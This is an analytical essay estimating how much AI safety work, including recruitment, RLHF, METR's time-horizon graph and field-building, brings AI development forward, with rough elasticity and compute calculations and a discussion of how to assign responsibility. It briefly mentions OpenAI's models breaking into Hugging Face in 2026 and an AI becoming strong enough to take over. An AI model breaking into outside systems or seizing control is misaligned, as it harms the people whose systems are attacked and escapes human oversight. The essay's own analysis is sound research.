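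Critics then asked how 80,000 Hours could tell safety jobs from capabilities jobs. They pointed to an opening for an alignment researcher at OpenAI, whose duties included writing efficient code for training models and finding new ways to use language models in alignment research. One critic thought there was a 60% chance that it was really a capabilities job. Barnes relied mainly on OpenAI's description of the team, and would stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or changed its goals to focus less on safety. This test is usable but slow, since a recruit could spend a year improving OpenAI's products before it gave a result. A team can also publish good safety papers while doing product work.

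Another objection was that OpenAI was the best-known AI company in the world, so anyone with the experience to do important safety work there had probably already heard of its vacancies. The job board would mostly influence people who were less informed or still undecided. This weakens the case that the listings do much good, but if the people they influence are mostly junior, it also limits how much the listings can accelerate AI.

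80,000 Hours rewrote the notice on these companies' vacancies and published revised advice the following month. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) explained that events over the past year had made the organization more concerned about such jobs, and summed up its view as "it's complicated". According to an abstract of the article, Koehler thinks that the great majority of roles at these companies probably speed up AI, including many outside research and engineering. 80,000 Hours also tells readers to be willing to leave if they conclude that their work is harmful. The organization now largely agrees with critics about what the jobs do, but still thinks some people should take them.

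Nobody has published figures on how many people laboratories have hired through the board or what those people did afterwards. A fifth of the people in Coefficient Giving's survey named 80,000 Hours among the four main influences on their careers, which suggests that the advice has an effect, though that figure also covers its articles, podcast and personal advising. 80,000 Hours could learn much more by asking people who took laboratory jobs on its recommendation what they work on now and whether they would have applied without it.

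## Estimating how much sooner AI arrives

Converting extra recruits and dollars into an estimate of how much sooner AI arrives requires an assumption about how research responds to them. Nobody has measured this response well, so any estimate is rough, but even a rough one can distinguish an effect of days from one of years.

### From extra researchers to days

Soon after ChatGPT's release, someone on a forum guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3%. The writer was apparently Christiano, since a reply credits him with the early work on human feedback. If a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1%, because they are not trying to. He called this a rough argument and told people to look at the facts of each case. Conjecture quotes Christiano making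 the same general point, that incidental progress from safety research is a small part of the total, and disputes it.

The guess implies an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. If speed is proportional to L^ε, where L is the number of researchers and ε is the elasticity, then

ε = log 1.03 / log 1.10 ≈ 0.3

At that elasticity, doubling the number of researchers would make progress only about 23% faster.

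Suppose a milestone is five years away at the normal speed. If progress is 3% faster, it arrives after 5/1.03 = 4.85 years, or about 53 days sooner. A 1% speed-up brings it forward by 18 days, and on Christiano's figures five years of careless safety research would bring it forward by less than that. The shift is smaller when less time is left, so if the milestone is one year away, a 3% speed-up brings it forward by only 11 days.

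Extra researchers add so little partly because of crowding. Laboratories already have people working on the most promising ideas, so newcomers get less promising ones or unknowingly repeat a rival's secret work. Researchers also share a limited number of chips. If a laboratory hires 10% more people without buying more chips, each person has 9% less computing power for experiments. By a related estimate, capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of progress toward advanced AI. The rest includes better chips, experience with products and training new people.

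People who argue about how much AI can speed up AI research have made similar guesses. One skeptic allowed that making engineering and experiments ten times as productive might double what human researchers achieve, with other parts of the work limiting the gain. That also implies an elasticity of 0.3 (log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.30). The agreement is partly luck, because both numbers are guesses and making engineering faster differs from adding engineers.

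The other side of that debate uses a thought experiment about a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company might well progress ten times more slowly, which suggests that talent matters far more than an elasticity of 0.3 implies. Both sides could be right, since ten slow researchers are a poor substitute for one who thinks ten times faster. In that case, 0.3 would be a fair guide to what typical recruits add but would understate what exceptional ones add.

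Christiano also made his guess before AI wrote most of the laboratories' code. In 2026, the workforce consists partly of AI agents, so hiring 10% more people adds less than 10% to the total labour unless the new hires also get agents to direct, and those agents need chips to run.

### From extra money to days

Money speeds up AI mainly by buying computing power. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that investors whom safety work attracted pay for a lasting 10% addition, so that in every quarter the industry gets 10% more computing power than it otherwise would have. It then reaches each level of capacity sooner by

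log 1.1 / log 2.5 ≈ 0.104 years, or 38 days

The 2.5-fold growth is in new chips, not all chips in use, but if sales keep growing at that rate for several years, the total will grow at about the same rate.

Other measures give similar or smaller shifts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is also about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also found that chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4.

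| What grows | Growth per year | Time shift from a lasting 10% addition |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold, 2023 | about 6× | 19 days |
| Computing power used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | about 5× | 22 days |
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | about 2.5× | 38 days |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | about 2.5× | 38 days |

Extra money therefore buys the least time during a boom, when the industry would soon have reached the same level anyway.

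The effect of buying extra chips for only one year fades quickly. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the past 12 months make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Buying 10% more for a year therefore leaves the total 6% higher at the end of that year, equal to 23 days of growth. The total is 2.4% higher a year later, equal to 9 days, and 1% higher the year after that, equal to 4 days. If the warnings of 2023 brought in extra money for only one year, little of the effect would remain by 2026, unless the money also led chip makers to build factories.

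#### Shortages and software

These figures assume that 10% more money buys 10% more computing power. When chips are scarce, much of the extra money only raises their price, and one buyer gets chips that another would have had. If higher prices absorbed 70% of the extra money (an invented figure), 10% more spending would buy 3% more chips, and the 38 days would fall to 12. Electricity is also a limit, because a laboratory cannot use more chips until it has the power to run them. Altman discussed why energy is "the binding constraint to chip-building" in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

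Chip shortages reduce this effect but do not eliminate it. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, so money that buys few chips this year may lead to more chips in three years. Money can also shift existing chips towards AGI development. If a frontier laboratory outbids a company that wanted chips to improve its advertising, AGI may arrive sooner even though the world has no more chips.

AI progress depends on better software as well as more chips. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021, Christiano guessed that human-level AI needed about ten more tenfold improvements in hardware and software combined, around half of them from hardware. He called the total "pretty made-up". If software improves as fast as hardware on this scale, adding 10% to the hardware makes AI arrive 19 days sooner instead of 38.

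However, laboratories also use chips to run the experiments that improve their software. Suppose that doubling both researchers and chips would double the speed of research. Chips would then have an elasticity of 0.7, and 10% more of them would make research almost 7% faster. A milestone five years away would arrive nearly four months sooner. Crowding makes this an upper limit, but the estimates still range from 12 days to four months, depending on assumptions that nobody has tested.

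#### The case of ChatGPT

In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion and that ChatGPT accounted for about $10 billion of it, or 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The calculation from computing power gives 4 to 10 days at the growth rate of 2023 and 8 to 19 days at the slower rate since, which is roughly in line with Christiano's estimate.

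Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release as a whole made AI arrive 1 to 4 weeks sooner, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought that each dollar invested because of ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as most AI investment because it was aimed more directly at AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than in his average estimate. Safety work accounts for only part of either figure. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks, while Christiano thought that RLHF had mattered much less.

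Christiano also complained that such estimates add up to more than the whole, since OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the invention of transformers and the release of ChatGPT cannot each explain most of the variation in AI investment. But he conceded that the effects can add up to more than the usual variation, because only their squares have to add up to the square of that variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². One cause could therefore have a $10 billion effect, but many others may have effects of the same size.

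### Rare events and misleading averages

All these estimates are for typical people and typical dollars, so they are misleading if a few rare events cause most of the acceleration. Suppose, using an invented number, that each person who trains in AI safety has a one-in-10,000 chance of accelerating AI by a year, for example by founding a leading laboratory. The average effect is 365/10,000, or about 0.04 days per recruit, which sounds negligible.

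The ordinary effect per recruit is smaller still. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and a programme trains 1,000 people. If one in nine of them goes into capabilities, as the ratio among MATS alumni suggests, the capabilities workforce grows by 1.1%. At an elasticity of 0.3, progress becomes 0.33% faster, so a milestone five years away arrives six days sooner. The rare event adds 37 days to the average speed-up, about six times as much.

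The 37 days are an average, and nobody would observe a shift of that size. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 trainees causes the event, in which case the programme brings AI forward by six days. If one does cause it, AI arrives more than a year sooner. One such event has a larger effect than about 60,000 trainees ordinarily would.

Surveys of alumni cannot show whether one in 10,000 is the right number, because even if it is, a group of 1,000 people will usually include nobody who causes such an event. Researchers would have to follow about 30,000 people and find no case before they could be 95% confident that the chance was lower than that.

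The chance that one recruit would bring AI forward by a year may once have been much higher. Only a few dozen people worked full time on AI risk in 2017, and some of OpenAI's safety researchers later co-founded Anthropic. But critics chose this example in hindsight, and nobody has shown that Anthropic brought AI forward by as much as a year. A recruit could also, in rare cases, delay AI, for instance by helping to negotiate an international slowdown. If a one-year delay is as likely as a one-year acceleration, the two cancel out. The average effect therefore depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities, and nobody knows either one.

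### Whether an early gain lasts

If AI is a year ahead of schedule in 2023, AGI may still arrive less than a year early. Better AI attracts money for building chip factories and power stations and for training doctoral students, but these all still take time. One estimate from the debate over safety research is that if AI looks a year more advanced today, AGI arrives only about half a year sooner. Early progress also uses up some gains that would have come anyway, such as larger training runs or obvious methods like RLHF, so later progress is slower than it would have been.

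On these numbers, safety researchers lose a year with weak systems and gain half a year with stronger ones. If a year with stronger systems is worth twice as much, because researchers can study something close to the real danger, they break even. Someone who thinks early theoretical work is just as valuable would count a net loss of half a year. Catch-up is also less complete for some gains than for others. Discovering a method early soon stops mattering if everyone was about to discover it, but a factory that opens a year early keeps producing chips.

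If capability grows exponentially, an early discovery brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, even though the gap in capability widens. This does not support Conjecture's worry that an early gain grows because progress compounds. Suppose capability grows as C₀e^(gt), where C₀ is its starting level and g its growth rate, and a discovery multiplies it by k. Every later milestone then arrives (ln k)/g sooner, whether it is one year away or twenty. If the discovery doubles capability, everything arrives one doubling time earlier.

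This remains true even if AI speeds up its own development, provided that the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, because the world then follows the same path from an earlier date. The time shift would grow only if the discovery brought something else forward by even more. This might happen if a surprising product frightened rivals into spending more than they would have if the same product had appeared a year later.

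A product's release date is therefore a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. In 2023 a critic of Anthropic guessed that the company's existence had already shortened AI timelines by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a competitor. The critic treated this as a minimum, since earlier releases attract talent and money that speed up later work.

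A defender of careful labs replied that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, it would still have gone on training models, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it appeared. If investors respond to what the best AI available can do, delaying ChatGPT by a few months would have made little difference once GPT-4 was out. If they take time to react to excitement about AI, it matters more when that excitement starts. The defender expected the truth to be somewhere in between, and added that a later ChatGPT would also have delayed policymakers' attention.

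The defender is right that releasing a product three months early does not necessarily bring AGI forward by three months. The laboratories that mattered most in early 2023 already had plenty of money, and the companies that ChatGPT inspired could not contribute much immediately. The critic also thought Anthropic had increased the pressure on computing power and costs, but could not estimate that effect, so the figure of three to five months excludes it.

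### How others respond

These time shifts shrink roughly in proportion to how much would have happened anyway. If the number of researchers grows by 10%, but 70% of the newcomers would have entered AI anyway, the real addition is 3%, progress is about 0.9% faster, and AI arrives 16 days sooner instead of 53. For a single idea the correction can be larger. A published safety test of GPT-4 may have inspired AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let GPT-4 work through a series of steps on its own. Other people were already building similar tools, so the test probably made a difference of a few weeks at most. Replacement can take years when a field is small, as it was when DeepMind was founded.

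A laboratory with the budget for 500 researchers will hire about 500, so a safety programme that sends it a good candidate mostly changes who gets the job. The laboratory will hire more people if the candidate is good enough to justify another post, or if a larger supply of candidates holds down pay. Rivals may then hire more people to keep up, which would speed up AI development further.

In 2026 an effective altruist applied similar reasoning to safety work itself, arguing that people should judge it by how much it shifts the equilibrium, in which companies do about as much safety work as their commercial interests justify. If a charity develops a safeguard that a company would have built within a few months, the company can adopt it and spend less on its own research. The charity's work is then useful but doesn't make AI much safer. The company might spend the savings on capabilities,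 but safety budgets are so small that this hardly matters.

The argument also applies to public alarm. Companies, voters and governments become more careful after accidents and relax when nothing goes wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, companies had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety, and calls for a slowdown grew. If better safeguards had prevented the break-in, they would also have prevented some of that reaction. Safety work can therefore speed up AI by removing warnings that would have slowed it down, even if it attracts no investors or recruits. The argument is a reason to prefer work that companies would not do for themselves and that leaves the warnings visible, such as political advocacy, ways to verify a treaty, and ambitious research on alignment.

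It applies only while AI is too weak to take over. After that, a safety failure may be a catastrophe, with no chance to learn from it. AI companies can also respond to advocacy by spending more on lobbying, although the extra spending may bring diminishing returns.

The equilibrium argument is hard to turn into a time shift because that requires predicting which accidents would lead governments to act. The Hugging Face break-in is the best test so far. In the months after it, OpenAI delayed Astra by a few weeks, but the US government refused to support a pause. If an accident of that size delays AI by only a few weeks, preventing one speeds up AI only slightly, and the accident itself may do more harm than the delay does good. A larger accident might change policy, but it would also hurt more people.

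A full counterfactual estimate leads to the same conclusions as the equilibrium argument because it includes everyone's responses. People go wrong when they ask only whether someone else would have done the same work, and not what companies and governments would have done if nobody had.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

Some people think the safety community once sped up AI a great deal but no longer does. When few researchers took AGI seriously, people worried about AI were a tiny part of the field but a much larger part of the group trying to build AGI. Suppose ten people join a field of 50. At an elasticity of 0.3, progress becomes 5.6% faster, and a milestone five years away arrives 97 days sooner. If the same ten join a field of 10,000, the milestone arrives about half a day sooner. The field sizes are invented, and the elasticity was probably different when the field was small, but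 the contrast would remain even if either were far off.

In the 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano argued that even if he worked full time to advance AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work on alignment. One participant, apparently Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, objected that if safety researchers are right about how AI will develop and most of the field is wrong, they may contribute as much as a far larger group. She thought Christiano's overall point still stood, but that he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other researchers.

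The scaling of language models fits her description. In the discussion that produced the estimate of 3%, its apparent author wrote that AI researchers consistently overvalue clever ideas and undervalue spending money on larger models. He thought that safety-minded people, to the extent they had sped up AI, had done so almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially by training GPT-3. He did not count this as incidental, because the people involved knew they were advancing capabilities. His figure of less than 1% therefore leaves out the acceleration he considered most plausible.

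This supports the view that the effect has shrunk. Every large AI company now knows that bigger models work better, so nobody can speed up AI again by correcting that mistake. Likewise, anyone who might build AGI already knows about the idea.

The main reply is that original thinkers still set the direction. Many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and people who follow a fashion are unlikely to work out what comes next. Those who think for themselves about advanced AI can work out what to build and then start building it. On this account, Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and DeepMind from far behind partly because its staff took superintelligence and self-improving AI more seriously. People who hold this view also argue that founding laboratories should count as capabilities work. If it does, the safety community's share of the past decade's progress looks large,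 and estimates that leave the laboratories out are much too low.

The reply is strong as a claim about the past, but events have weakened it as a forecast. Self-improving AI was once unfashionable, and most of Anthropic's competitors ignored it. By late 2026 the leading laboratories were using AI to do a growing share of their research, and investors were reading about it in Anthropic's share prospectus. An independent thinker could still speed up AI by finding an idea as neglected as scaling was in 2019, and the safety community may contain more such people than its size suggests. But that person would now have to find the idea before thousands of researchers and AI agents looking for the same thing.

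## Counting diffuse effects when judging one research result

An accurate estimate of how much the safety field speeds up AI would not settle how to judge a single paper. Suppose a funder paid for a paper on monitoring AI systems. The method works, and two laboratories use it. But a venture capitalist has also quoted the paper in a letter to clients, and two students who entered AI because of the paper now train models at a frontier laboratory. The funder must decide whether the letter and the students' work made the paper less worth funding.

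The quality of a paper as research depends on its methods and findings, so a journal's referees can ignore its diffuse effects. But a funder wants to improve the world, so it has reason to count the paper's effects on investment and careers among the results of its grant. Researchers have the same reason to consider these effects when choosing a topic or deciding how much to publicize a result.

### Three accounting rules

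Under the technical rule, a funder ignores diffuse effects and counts only a paper's technical contribution, minus any technical side effect, such as a method that also improves products. Under the average rule, the funder estimates how much the whole field speeds up AI through attention, money and careers, and subtracts an equal share from the value of every paper. Under the tracing rule, the funder subtracts only effects that an assessor can trace to the paper and that its authors could have foreseen.

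The technical rule needs the least information, because a researcher can test a model's general abilities with and without the new method. It also has a philosophical defence, which Douglas (2014) calls scientific isolationism in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. This is the view that scientists may choose their research without morally assessing how people will use it. Its defenders say that nobody can predict those uses. Douglas answers that a government faces similar uncertainty when it decides whether to let arms manufacturers sell weapons to rebels in a civil war, and few people think it may ignore what the rebels are likely to do with the weapons.

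Defenders also say that someone else would soon publish the same result. Douglas's counterexample is the research that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 the scientists involved agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas finds a division of labour more promising, with governments or expert bodies assessing the uses and scientists doing the science, but concludes that even this justifies only a very weak form of isolationism. No such body seems to exist for AI safety research.

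Under the technical rule, researchers benefit from publicity, but its side effects don't count against them. An author who presents a result as proof that AGI is two years away will attract more readers than one who presents it soberly, and the paper's assessment won't suffer.

The average rule requires an estimate of the whole field's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diffuse effects of a year's safety research bring AI forward by 30 days and that the field publishes 3,000 papers that year. The rule then assigns each paper 0.01 days, or about 14 minutes. Because the deduction is the same for every paper, it cannot change which of two papers ranks higher. It matters only when a funder compares safety research with something else, such as campaigning for a treaty. Even then, the funder needs to know the effect of additional research now, which an average that includes the founding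 of DeepMind and OpenAI probably overstates.

Researchers also gain almost nothing from being careful under the average rule. Someone who prevents a day of acceleration by turning down a publicity campaign reduces the acceleration assigned to their paper by only 1/3,000 of a day, or about 29 seconds. A funder could instead divide the 30 days among papers according to press coverage, so that a paper with a tenth of the field's coverage would be assigned three days. That would be fairer, but press coverage is a crude guide to what influences investors, and the total would still be a guess.

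The tracing rule is the most demanding. An assessor needs evidence that particular people acted because of the paper, a judgment about what they would have done otherwise, and some idea of what its authors could have known. Upworthy Science's *Who’s Responsible If a Scientist’s Work Is Used for Harm?* defends this last requirement, arguing that scientists are responsible for unintended uses of their work if those uses were readily foreseeable. The standard has to be what authors could have foreseen, because judging them only on what they did foresee would give them a reason not to think about how their work might be used.

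Tracing misses effects that are too small or too private to follow. If a thousand papers each make investors slightly more confident, no single paper changes how much they invest, so the effect counts against none of them. Douglas gives a reason to care about such effects anyway, which is that a scientist may have a duty not to join a group that together does harm, even if their own part is negligible. Many people think about carbon emissions this way. The tracing rule also gives researchers a reason to write so that nobody outside the field can understand them, since this could reduce the effects counted against them, but then voters and legislators could not use the work either.

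### Three results under the rules

METR's time-horizon graph reached both investors and people campaigning for a slowdown. Under the technical rule, only its quality as a measurement matters. Nguyen and Fithian think its key idea is to use human working time as a scale. A reader who knows no machine learning can understand that GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes.

Under the tracing rule, this clarity counts against the graph as well as for it, because it made investors' interest easier to foresee. In an online discussion, *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one participant objects that a test designed to convince doubters will also convince those with money for capabilities research. Another replies that tests of AI's skill at machine-learning research can show when laboratories are about to automate their own work, which governments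 and safety researchers would want to know.

In March 2025, METR could have guessed that some investors would use the graph. After Sequoia based a forecast on it in January 2026, METR could no longer doubt this, so the later updates meet the foresight condition more clearly than the original paper does.

It is harder to settle how much speed-up to count against the graph. Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that the graph caused investment that brought AI forward by five days. The expected speed-up is half a day, 50 times the average. But if the assessor also sees a 5% chance that the graph will help bring about a 30-day slowdown, the expected slowdown is a day and a half, which outweighs the speed-up. These probabilities are invented, and modest changes to them would reverse the result.

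The technical rule is harder to apply to RLHF. It counts the speedup from making language models more useful but not the speedup from the excitement that followed, so someone has to decide how much came from each. The average rule's 14 minutes is far too little if Habryka is right that RLHF brought AI forward by at least four weeks, and probably too little even on Christiano's view.

Under the tracing rule, people's responsibility depends on when they did the work. Researchers experimenting with human feedback in 2017 could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT. The people who later prepared the method for use in products could foresee commercial success, though few expected so much of it, so they should bear more responsibility than the earlier researchers. One participant in the debate over RLHF argued that critics should object when a laboratory deliberately creates hype, not when safety research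 makes a product viable. If OpenAI did deliberately create hype about its chatbot, the managers who decided to do so bear some of the responsibility.

A proof about when one AI system can check another's honesty might have only 40 readers and draw in no money or recruits. An assessor would then count diffuse effects against it only under the average rule. An assessor using the tracing rule should still reassess the proof after a few years, because a neglected idea can become useful later, as chain-of-thought prompting did.

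| | Time-horizon graph | RLHF | Little-read proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical rule | No charge | A charge for more useful models, none for the excitement | No charge |
| Average rule | 14 minutes | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Tracing rule | A charge for investment, with credit for any slowdown | A small charge for the early research, a larger one for preparing it for products | No charge so far |

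The graph is the clearest example of why the choice of rule matters, because nearly all its side effects are diffuse and the technical rule leaves them out. Tracing is the best of the three rules for judging a single result, because only it distinguishes a graph that investors follow from a proof that nobody has read. It will miss many small effects, so a funder deciding how large the field should be also needs an estimate of the whole field's effects.

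### Dividing credit among several causes

When an assessor traces an effect to a paper, other people usually helped cause it too. Suppose an AI company starts 12 months earlier than it otherwise would have because a writer's essay persuaded an engineer to found it and a funder paid for it. If either the writer or the funder had not acted, the company would not have started early, so each has a counterfactual effect of 12 months. Adding these effects gives a total of 24 months, twice the actual change.

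The Shapley value avoids this double counting. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), its original purpose in theoretical economics was to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Whichever of the writer and the funder joins first adds nothing, and the other adds 12 months. Each therefore gets an average of 6 months, and the total is 12.

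In general, let v(S) be the number of months gained if only the people in group S act, and let n be the number of contributors. Contributor i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of people in the group. The second bracket is what i adds to the group, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

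Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends this method to effective altruists. The shares always add up to the total, contributors who play the same part get the same share, and someone who never makes a difference gets nothing. Sempere also applies it to harm. Suppose ten people each publish a copy of GPT-2, and the first copy does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so nobody did any harm by counterfactual accounting. Conjecture sees the same problem in excusing many small accelerations one by one. The Shapley method instead assigns 1 million units of harm to each person.

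The method can account for contributors who are partly replaceable. Suppose the funder could have started the company 9 months early without the writer, and the writer could have achieved nothing alone. The writer adds nothing if counted first and 3 months if counted second, so the writer is credited with the average, 1.5 months, and the funder with 10.5. Someone has to estimate the 9 months, because nobody observed it. With ten contributors there are 1,024 possible groups, and someone has to estimate a figure for each.

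The shares also depend on whom the assessor counts as a contributor. If the funder is really two investors, both necessary, each of the three people gets 4 months, and the writer's share falls by a third although the writer did the same thing. Sempere gives a larger example, in which a charity's reminders raise vaccination rates in an Indian state. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies.

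*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that this kind of responsibility share can be used to compare contributors only within a single model of the events. If an assessor gives one paper a quarter of the responsibility for a company and another paper a tenth of the responsibility for a funding round, that does not show that the first paper did more harm.

The Shapley value also doesn't settle what anyone should do next. Suppose two donors can each give $1,000. A project that needs both gifts produces 15 units of good, and a smaller project that needs only one produces 10. If the first donor has already paid for the larger project, the second does more good by completing it. But an equal split would give the second donor only 7.5 units of credit for this, against 10 for the smaller project, so a donor who wanted the most credit would choose the smaller one.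 Defenders of the Shapley value reply that the first gift is now fixed, so the second donor should get credit for the full 15. Likewise, Anthropic exists whatever a researcher publishes tomorrow, so the researcher should consider what publication would change rather than how to divide the credit for Anthropic.

Finally, the value does not depend on the writer's intentions. It is 6 months whether the writer wanted the company to exist or wrote an essay begging people not to start it.

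### Harm that runs through other people's choices

After a safety researcher publishes a graph, an investor who reads it may decide to fund a laboratory, whose staff then decide what to build. Many people feel that each free choice by the investor and the staff reduces the researcher's responsibility for any more capable AI that results.

In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) examines this feeling through cases such as a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, allowing a vandal to wreck property with it. Under a principle stated by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the first person is normally not criminally responsible if a second person freely and knowingly causes the harm. English and American law contain versions of this principle, but its moral basis is unclear. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish called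 its origin "a bit mysterious", and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler called it an intuition in search of a foundation.

Part of the intuition that an investor's choice makes a research result less responsible for harm comes from probability. If a graph raises the chance that an investor funds a reckless laboratory by 5 percentage points, and the funding raises the chance of a serious accident by 10 percentage points, the graph adds only half a percentage point to the risk. An assessor who has already multiplied these numbers should not reduce the risk attributed to the graph again because the investor had a choice. Splitting that risk with the investor by Shapley value is a third reduction, and an assessor who makes all three will count almost none of a real effect.

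Bazargan-Forward argues that the later person's free choice makes that person's conduct worse, but leaves open whether it makes the earlier person's conduct any better. The vandal wrongs the owner of the property and also the worker, who now owes compensation for damage the worker never wanted. On this view, an investor who uses a safety researcher's graph to fund a reckless laboratory wrongs the researcher too. The researcher can have a fair complaint against the investor and still bear some responsibility.

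The law on causation protects safety researchers less than they might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions under which a later actor breaks the chain between an earlier act and a harm. The later actor must act voluntarily, be seriously culpable, and have a motive that the earlier actor did not supply. If a researcher's graph persuades an investor to buy, the motive came from the graph. Most investors in AI also believe they are doing nothing wrong, so they would rarely count as seriously culpable.

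Bazargan-Forward distinguishes between enabling people to act, by giving them the means, and motivating them, by drawing their attention to a reason to act. RLHF enabled companies to make better chatbots, while a warning or a graph of AI progress mostly motivates people. Bazargan-Forward suspects that the difference matters morally but does not say how. A graph that accurately shows how fast AI is improving gives investors good reasons to invest, and they are likely to act on them. This weakens one possible argument that motivating is the lesser wrong, which is that investors can weigh the reasons and reject them.

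A funder can rate a paper lower without blaming its authors. *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results* argues that researchers who carefully tried to predict and limit misuse owe only agent regret if their work is misused anyway. Agent regret is what a careful driver feels after hitting a child who ran into the road. The driver did nothing wrong but, unlike a bystander, caused the harm. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) warns against using "dual use", the label for research with both good and harmful applications, as a moral accusation, and recommends precautions in proportion to the risk.

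### The symmetry argument

Critics who accuse the safety movement of speeding up AI often count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the movement's effects. Oliver Habryka and Asya Bergal, a grant-maker who funds field-building, reply that anyone who counts effects this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. If the movement is responsible for companies that its ideas and contacts helped to start, it is also responsible for the public concern and the research field that grew from the same ideas.

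Habryka counts as a benefit the long and well-known record of taking the danger seriously for altruistic reasons, which people can now draw on when they wonder what to do about AI. He thinks this may outweigh the harm from acceleration. Bergal doubts that slower progress would have given society much useful time to improve. Her intuition is that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks with less awareness and been worse off.

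A critic who counts the diffuse harms of AI safety work should also count its diffuse benefits. Suppose the laboratories did 100 units of harm by speeding up AI development, the safety movement's own research did 20 units of good, and public concern did some unknown amount of good, X. A critic who leaves out public concern will get a total of −80, however large X is. Counting all three effects gives X − 80.

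Symmetry determines how to count the effects but not whether X is more than 80, so the net effect could still be positive or negative. Habryka accepts this, since he considers it plausible but not obvious that field-building has done more harm than good so far if the laboratories are counted. Bergal is more confident, but she relies on an intuition about a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

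An assessor must also apply the replaceability argument equally to the movement's harms and benefits. Defenders of the movement often say that someone else would have started an AGI laboratory within a few years. By the same reasoning, someone else might have raised the alarm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could have become worried by watching chatbots improve, and the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 would have frightened people even if nobody had written about AI risk in 2005. But companies stood to earn billions by building AGI, while hardly anyone could earn money from alignment research before chatbots existed, so the research would probably have taken longer to replace than the laboratories, with public concern somewhere in between.

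The argument also assumes that benefits can make up for harms. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose a risk of death on people without their consent will not accept public concern as compensation, even if X is very large.

The movement's total good and harm matters less for judging a single result than either side suggests. A hospital that cures a thousand patients and infects fifty has done far more good than harm, but it should still disinfect its instruments. Habryka himself thinks that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. Roughly, he asks whether a programme gives people incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves, or to help others understand what is happening. A funder can support the good kind and stop funding the bad, whatever the movement's total effect so far.

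At this smaller scale, it is still useful to hold harms and benefits to the same standard of evidence. If a quotation in an investor's essay is enough to show that METR's graph attracted money, a quotation in a senator's speech is enough to show that it built support for regulation. An assessor who demands proof that the senator would otherwise have stayed silent should demand the same kind of proof about the investor.

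### What an assessor could record

Funders know little about the side effects of their own grants. A grant-maker at a fund that supports AI safety admitted that the fund had not tracked harm well enough to name its ten worst grants, though it was working on this. Much of the evidence is public, and an assessor could collect it in a few hours per paper.

The intended audience is the easiest thing to record. Before publication, a paper's authors could write down whom they want to reach, whether they plan a press release, and who else is likely to be interested. This would give a later record of what they foresaw, which is easy to misremember. Prominence is also simple to measure, through press mentions, downloads and citations. These counts are best compared with those of similar papers from the same month, since AI papers in general get more attention during a boom.

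Who cites a result and why is better evidence of its effects than its prominence. An assessor could take 50 documents that mention a paper and sort them into safety research, capabilities research, product announcements, investment advice and policy. A mention does not prove influence, so the assessor should also note whether each document's argument would hold without the paper. Sequoia's forecast, for example, depended on METR's growth rate for its dates, although the firm had other reasons to believe in agents. This method misses people who act on a result without citing it, but interviews with a few investors and founders could show how common they are.

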